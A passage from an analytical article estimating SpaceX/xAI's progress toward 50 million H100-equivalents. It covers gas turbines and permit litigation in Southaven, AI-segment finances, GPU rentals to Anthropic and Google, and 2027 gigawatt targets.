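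The number of turbines in Southaven grew from 18 in August 2025 to 27 around the end of the year. It reached 46 by May 2026, as Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* reported, and 69 by mid-July. Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists each turbine's expected output, between 13 and 30 MW, for a total of about 1.7 GW (own calculation).

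Turbines are poorly suited to the way AI training uses electricity. The chips in a training run pause together whenever they exchange results, so the load can drop and jump back within moments. Hugging Face's *Power, Heat, and Intelligence* explains that these swings can damage equipment and destabilize a grid unless something between the data center and its power source absorbs them. To absorb the swings, xAI uses Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries that charge when the chips pause and discharge when they resume. Colossus 1 has 119 of them, with roughly 120 MW of capacity, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects. Colossus 2 has its own battery facility, which Epoch saw connected to the building in September 2025.

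### The permanent plant and the grid

SpaceXAI is replacing the trailers with a 1.2 GW plant of 41 permanent turbines at the same site in Southaven. Mississippi granted the plant an air permit in March 2026, but supply problems delayed some of the turbines, and Cleanview found none of the 41 in place in mid-May.

Colossus 2 drew almost no power from the public grid until 2026. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that Memphis's city utility supplied less than 160 MW to the two Colossus sites combined. Nearly all of it must have gone to Colossus 1, since Cleanview found no utility power at Colossus 2. On 20 August 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved a load of more than 100 MW for MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI subsidiary that owns the site. SpaceXAI has to build the power lines and transformers itself.

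Musk wrote on 29 November that the company was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts and that this would bring "almost a gigawatt of additional power". He did not say when. At the time, the August approval was the only approval on public record, and its stated minimum is about a tenth of the power Musk described.

These supplies determine how fast the site can grow. Under the Mississippi order, 11 of the temporary turbines had to stop in August and 16 more have to stop by the end of December. That leaves about 1.4 GW of temporary power in early December and 1.2 GW in January (own calculation). The hardware in Epoch's current estimate would draw 1.5 to 1.7 GW at full load, including cooling. Data centers use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, so the remaining turbines can cover typical use but not peaks.

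Doubling the site would raise the full load to between 3 and 3.5 GW. To supply that in January, SpaceXAI would need the temporary turbines, the whole permanent plant and Musk's full gigawatt from TVA running within a month of his post. Meeting Epoch's forecast for March would take 2.1 to 2.5 GW, which the temporary turbines and a finished permanent plant could just about deliver.

### The fight over the permits

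On 14 April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court over the 27 turbines then running without a permit. The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a source that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. According to NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and were probably the largest industrial source of them in greater Memphis. A permit would have required xAI to install the best available pollution controls.

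According to the complaint, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night because of the noise, and a couple whose household has a history of respiratory illness has cut back on time outdoors and family visits. Residents have filed a separate suit over the noise.

The legal dispute is over whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile. Federal rules define a stationary turbine as one that is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", and say that it may sit on a vehicle for portability. That wording fits the Southaven turbines closely. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* says the US Environmental Protection Agency has also ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, but the regulation's text independently supports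 its side.

In its order of 30 July 2026, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality agreed with MZX Tech that the turbines had not violated the state's air permitting rules. In return, the company had to stop bringing in new turbines after 15 July 2026, report every two weeks on those it shuts down, and retire the last by 14 July 2027. The state let 13 turbines run past their original twelve months, until the end of 2026, because their catalytic filters can meet the permanent plant's emission limits. Only 14 of the 69 turbines have such filters, and the others inject purified water, a simpler way to reduce nitrogen oxides.

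The Memphis Flyer reported that SpaceXAI presented the agreement as a transition to permanent power under a Clean Air Act permit. Environmental groups replied that it allowed another year of "illegal air pollution into communities", as quoted in the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. They have also opposed the permanent plant. The NAACP (2026) complained that the state held the permit hearing on an election day, nearly three hours' drive from the people affected.

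Earthjustice announced on 20 October that the federal judge had refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the NAACP's case, and on 30 October that the court had also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The state's order requires all 27 turbines in the complaint to stop by 31 December, so a ruling against those alone would have little effect on the power supply. An injunction covering the 42 newer turbines would be far more serious, because it would remove about 1.2 GW that the permanent plant and grid link might not yet be able to replace. The NAACP is also seeking penalties for each day of violation, but fines would matter little to a company that has put tens of billions of dollars into the site.

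### The score in December 2026

Epoch's newest figures for the two sites give the following (own calculation):

- 1,475,000 + 276,000 ≈ 1.75 million H100e, or 3.5% of 50 million.
- About 16.5 of the 60 months have passed, or 27% of the time.
- Doubling every eight months from 280,000 would have given about 1.2 million by now.

SpaceXAI is therefore nearly five months ahead of the steady path. Its computing power has doubled about every six months since July 2025, and doubling every nine months from now on would be enough to reach the goal on time. SpaceXAI would still be slightly ahead if Epoch's estimate were 1.4 times too high. These figures count the chips that SpaceXAI owns, including those it rents to other companies.

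On the nine-month schedule, SpaceXAI would need 3.5 million H100e by September 2027. If it added them all at Colossus 2 with chips similar to its current ones, the site would need more than 3 GW at full load. By then the temporary turbines will be gone, and the permanent plant and the TVA connection would supply at most about 2.2 GW. To stay on schedule, the company will need more efficient chips, more power in Memphis, or data centers elsewhere.

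## The goal inside SpaceX in 2026: paying tenants and a 10-gigawatt plan

SpaceX plans to get around the power shortage in Memphis by building elsewhere, on a far larger scale. It wants to add about 10 GW of computing hardware in 2027, and it rents machines to xAI's competitors to help pay for the expansion. Musk mentioned neither this expansion nor the rentals in his July 2025 post.

SpaceX's merger with xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI had bought X in March 2025, so SpaceX acquired Grok, the social network and the data centers together. It put them in one AI segment, which it has since renamed "Super Intelligence". SpaceX sold shares to the public in June.

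### What the AI business costs

The filing for the share sale showed how much xAI had been losing. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, as Tunguz noted, while Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, earned $4.4 billion. Capital spending on AI came to $12.7 billion that year, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, and has since risen steeply:

| Quarter of 2026 | AI revenue | AI capital spending |
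|---|---|---|
| First | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second | $2.6 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third | $7.6 billion | $16.4 billion |

The segment lost $1.3 billion in the second quarter and made an operating profit of $431 million in the third. That profit reflects only part of the spending on new chips, because accounting spreads a chip's cost over several years. Before depreciation, interest and taxes, the segment earned about $5 billion in the third quarter, less than a third of what it spent on new equipment. Investors supplied most of the rest. In SpaceX (2026), the transcript of the company's August earnings call, finance chief Bret Johnsen said the share sale had raised $85.7 billion and a bond sale another $25 billion, part of which repaid an earlier loan.

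SpaceX reports its computing capacity as nameplate compute, the full power draw of all installed chips, whether or not they are running. The figure rose from 0.4 GW in mid-2025 to 1 GW in March 2026 and 1.4 GW in June. These numbers fit outside measurements better than xAI's claim of a million H100-equivalents did. Adding about 300 MW for Colossus 1 to Epoch's June estimate for Colossus 2 gives 1.25 GW (own calculation), about 10% less than SpaceX reported.

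### Who uses the machines

Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Grok, became the first big tenant in May 2026. It rents about 325,000 GPUs at the two Colossus sites. According to the filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), the price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. Google rents about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month. In July SpaceX signed further contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October.

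Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic, probably because Anthropic's share includes older chips from Colossus 1. If Google's GPUs are GB300s, they draw about 225 MW, and the rent comes to $49 billion a year per gigawatt (own calculation). Johnsen told investors that new computing equipment pays for itself in less than a year. At Epoch's cost figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, Google's rent would cover the cost in about nine months, before running costs, while Anthropic's lower rate would take longer.

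But either side can end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice, so at any moment Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion of the $45 billion. Google has similar terms, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Such terms make it easy for a customer to sign, but SpaceX will have difficulty borrowing against the contract.

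Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* called the Anthropic deal the best evidence that SpaceX's AI plans make commercial sense. The deal shows that the data centers can earn money even if Grok fails. That is very important for Musk's goal because xAI's own fundraising would have covered only a fraction of the cost.

### What is left for Grok

Musk stated the goal as xAI's own, and at the time xAI was using nearly all of its chips to train Grok. A rough estimate of what remains for SpaceX's own use starts from the 1.75 million H100e at the two sites in late November (own calculation):

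- If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 and takes the rest of its GPUs from Colossus 2, it uses about 520,000 H100e.
- Google's 110,000 GPUs, counted as GB300s, are another 280,000.
- The July contracts, at Google's price per GPU, would take about 340,000 more.

That leaves about 600,000 H100e, almost exactly what Epoch estimated xAI was using in December 2025. On these assumptions, tenants have taken up all the growth since then. If only computing power that the company uses itself counts toward the goal, the company is a little over 1% of the way there instead of 3.5%.

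SpaceX has not committed to a fixed split of its computing power. Musk said in August that "maybe 10%" would go to training Grok, and far more to inference and outside customers. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reported that SpaceX is reserving most future capacity for outside customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues instead assume that SpaceX will keep half of the capacity it adds in 2027 for Grok and for Cursor, the coding software company it has bought. In October, Musk said that most of the capacity might eventually go to Grok Bot, a new assistant that SpaceX wants to sell to companies as a virtual employee.

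Even 10 percent of 50 million H100e would be 5 million, or 18 times the size of Colossus 1 on the day Musk announced the goal. Musk said on the October earnings call that SpaceX also plans a dedicated training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units by the end of June 2027. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reproduces the call in Chinese. If a unit is one GPU, the cluster would have 3.9 million H100e in FP8 (own calculation), more than twice what SpaceX now owns.

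Grok 5, the model that Musk linked to AGI in 2025, has taken longer than he suggested. According to the filing, SpaceX was still training it at Colossus 2 in May. In July the company released Grok 4.5 instead. In August Musk announced versions 4.6 and 4.7 for the following weeks and said Grok 5 should come out "before the end of this year". His claims have also become more modest. In October he said the new training cluster could make Grok the best model, or at least a very competitive one.

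### Two sets of targets for 2027

Musk gives one target for computing hardware and a larger one for the power and cooling to support it. Headline writers have often confused the two.

| Target | As put in August 2026 | As put in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate compute, end of 2026 | over 2 GW | 2.5 to 3 GW |
| Nameplate compute, end of 2027 | closer to 10 GW than 5 | about 13 GW, after adding 10 GW during the year |
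| Power and cooling in 2027 | 20 GW online by year-end, with 15 GW more likely | 20 GW added during the year |

The power target is deliberately higher because GPUs cost far more than turbines and chillers, and Musk would rather have unused power than idle chips. He also expects about a quarter of the power projects to run late, which is how he got from 20 GW to 15.

Only the compute target counts toward 50 million H100e. Musk said he was fairly confident of adding 10 GW and would be surprised if the total was below 13 GW at the end of 2027. He also gave a rate of about 200,000 GB300s a month for the rest of 2026 and the same monthly rate in 2027, mostly with Rubin chips. At 3 kilowatts per Rubin chip, that pace would add only 7.2 GW in a year. Reaching 10 GW would take nearly 280,000 chips a month (own calculation).

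The target for the end of 2026 is already in doubt. Colossus 1 and Epoch's late-November estimate for Colossus 2 add up to about 1.55 GW, so SpaceX would have to add roughly another gigawatt in five weeks. At 200,000 GB300s a month, it would add less than half of that.

### The case for 10 GW

SemiAnalysis has made the most detailed public case that the plan is feasible. In August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected SpaceX to reach about 10 GW by the end of 2027, mainly because it builds quickly. A building at Colossus 2 nicknamed MiniHard, the first that Musk's team had put up on empty land, started to go up in March 2026 and was on course to hold 450 to 500 MW after about five months. If SpaceX can repeat that pace, it does not need all its sites under way at the start of the year.

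By 3 November SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They had identified more than 9 GW of capacity in total, including a site at Starbase, SpaceX's launch complex in Texas. They expected the next building near Colossus 2, on a former gun range in Mississippi, to take about four months. For scale, they wrote that 13 GW would roughly equal all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999.

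SemiAnalysis sells data on data centers, energy and chips to investors and the industry, and both articles advertise those products. It gains from the attention dramatic forecasts attract, but would lose customers if its forecasts kept proving wrong. Its record on Musk's sites is fairly good. It told subscribers in June about a 2027 order of 5 to 10 GW circulating among suppliers, six weeks before Musk spoke publicly of such a target. But the 3.6 GW under construction is little more than a third of the planned 10 GW, and an identified site may lack a permit, power supply or chips.

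### Who would pay

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate the cost at $50 billion per gigawatt, or $500 billion for 10 GW. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. It plans capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, which would bring its 2026 total to $83 billion to $88 billion, including rockets and satellites (own calculation). The 2027 plan would require about six times that total.

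Rent could cover part of the difference. If SpaceX rented out all 3 GW that it hopes to have at the start of 2027, at Google's price, it would collect about $150 billion a year, enough for 3 or 4 GW of new capacity (own calculation). Buildings finished early in 2027 could help pay for later ones. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to cover much of the rest by letting SpaceX pay for chips later, and suspects that this is why Musk agreed to buy only from Nvidia. Neither Nvidia nor SpaceX has announced such an arrangement. Musk says he chose Nvidia because Vera Rubin is the best design.

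Tenants will pay these prices only while the machines earn them more than the rent. SemiAnalysis, which names Microsoft as a likely tenant for 3 GW, calculates from its own simulations that OpenAI or Anthropic can take in over $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models. Those margins depend on computing power staying scarce. If other companies also finish large data centers in 2027 and 2028, rents will probably fall, and customers with 90-day contracts can quickly demand the lower price. The analyst Craig Moffett has argued that the buildout needs customers outside the technology sector, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX does not report how much of its AI revenue comes from such customers.

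Wall Street's forecasts before the October results implied much slower growth. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that analysts expected, on average, capital spending of about $70 billion in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028, including nearly $23 billion for Starlink. Excluding Starlink, the 2028 figure would pay for at most 3.5 GW that year at $50 billion per gigawatt (own calculation). The 2026 forecast was too low, since SpaceX's own guidance is at least $13 billion higher, but the 2028 forecast falls short of $500 billion a year by far more than that.

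### Chips, turbines and deadlines

Using 10 GW would take about 3.3 million Rubin chips at 3 kilowatts each, or 45% of all the GPUs that UBS expected Nvidia to make in 2026. Musk says he has an "understanding" with Nvidia that SpaceX will get a very significant share of Nvidia's 2027 output, which is weaker than a published contract. He has changed his mind about the bottleneck. In August he called memory the limiting factor, saying output was growing 20% a year while demand was growing 200%. In October he said that power, cooling and infrastructure held back AI more than chips did. Memory production can't have caught up in eleven weeks, so SpaceX may have secured its own supply, or Musk may be underrating the problem.

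Supplying the electricity is at least as hard. With cooling, 10 GW of hardware needs 12 to 14 GW. If SpaceX generated all of it with turbines like the 69 it had in Southaven in July, it would need roughly 500 to 800 of them (own calculation). The lower number is based on the 1.7 GW of total output listed in Mississippi's order, and the higher one on the just over 1.2 GW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give for the same turbines. Knuhtsen and colleagues count a little over 8 GW of power supply under Musk's control, which is less than the capacity of the sites they have identified. They say that SpaceX often finds the power for a site after construction has started. Mississippi's lenient ruling on trailer-mounted turbines does not bind other states.

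On the August call, Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley asked how confident Musk was about permits, chips and turbines. Musk cited his 20 GW target, SpaceX's skill with hardware and the understanding with Nvidia, but did not mention permits. SpaceX was more cautious in its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), which lists power, GPUs and financing among the things the company might fail to obtain.

Musk's record with deadlines is mixed. He finished Colossus 1 about a year early, but Colossus 2 reached its announced size five to seven months late. In August he expected Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, to fly at least once a day within about a year. By October he had lowered that to two flights a week in the second half of 2027. His data center forecasts deserve more trust than his rocket forecasts because buildings are already going up at several sites.

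### Ten gigawatts in H100-equivalents

Allowing 3 kilowatts per Rubin chip, a little more than in Nvidia's reference design, the 3.3 million chips in 10 GW come to 29 million H100e in FP8 or 13 million in BF16. SpaceX should also have about 3 million H100e by the end of 2026 if it meets its target for the year. The table adds the two together for three rates of building (own calculation):

| Added in 2027 | Total at end of 2027, FP8 | Total at end of 2027, BF16 |
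|---|---|---|
| 10 GW, Musk's plan | 32 million H100e | 16 million H100e |
| 5 GW, half the plan | 18 million H100e | 10 million H100e |
| 3.5 GW, analysts' 2028 budget | 13 million H100e | 8 million H100e |

A steady path to the 2030 goal, doubling every eight months from July 2025, requires only about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2027. Every case in the table is more than twice that. Musk's plan for 2027 is therefore far more ambitious than his goal for 2030, and SpaceX could fall well short of it and still be on schedule for 2030. If computing power is counted in FP8, the full 10 GW could arrive two years late, in early 2030, without falling behind the steady path. In BF16, it could arrive about a year and a half late.

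Switching to an older chip would set SpaceX back more than most delays would. If Rubin arrived late and SpaceX filled the 10 GW with GB300s, it would gain only about 12 million H100e, because GB300s provide less computing power per watt.

After 2027, with Musk's plan complete, SpaceX would need another 18 million H100e if computing power is counted in FP8, or about 6 GW of Rubin chips. Counted in BF16, it would need 34 million, or about 25 GW (own calculation). Better chips would reduce both figures, but in the BF16 case SpaceX would still have to make its largest purchases in 2028 and 2029. The most dangerous setbacks before July 2030 are therefore ones that stop the buying altogether, such as tenants giving notice at the same time or lenders refusing to finance another round. Opening a building nine months late would matter much less.

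### Terafab and data centers in orbit

SpaceX has two longer-term plans for getting past the limits on chips and power. Terafab is a chip factory project in Texas that aims eventually to produce a terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing hardware a year. TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026) describes it as a $55 billion factory with Intel. Terafab is unlikely to supply many chips by July 2030. TSMC has decades of experience that SpaceX lacks, yet its first Arizona factory, begun in 2021, didn't start volume production until the end of 2024. Terafab's chips would also need the same scarce memory as Nvidia's. The site may help sooner as a data center, since Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to include one for outside customers.

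The second plan is to put AI computers on solar-powered satellites. SpaceX eventually wants to launch 100 GW of them a year, according to The Decoder. SpaceX's filing gave 2028 as the earliest start, but in August Musk said the first model, Starmind, would begin launching in 2027. He described it as essentially one Vera Rubin NVL72, a computer with 72 GPUs, so each satellite would provide about 640 H100e in FP8. Supplying a tenth of the 50 million would take about 7,900 satellites (own calculation). In mid-2026, after seven years of launches, SpaceX had about 10,200 working Starlink satellites in orbit. Starship, the rocket meant to carry the heavier new satellites, reached orbit for the first time that September.
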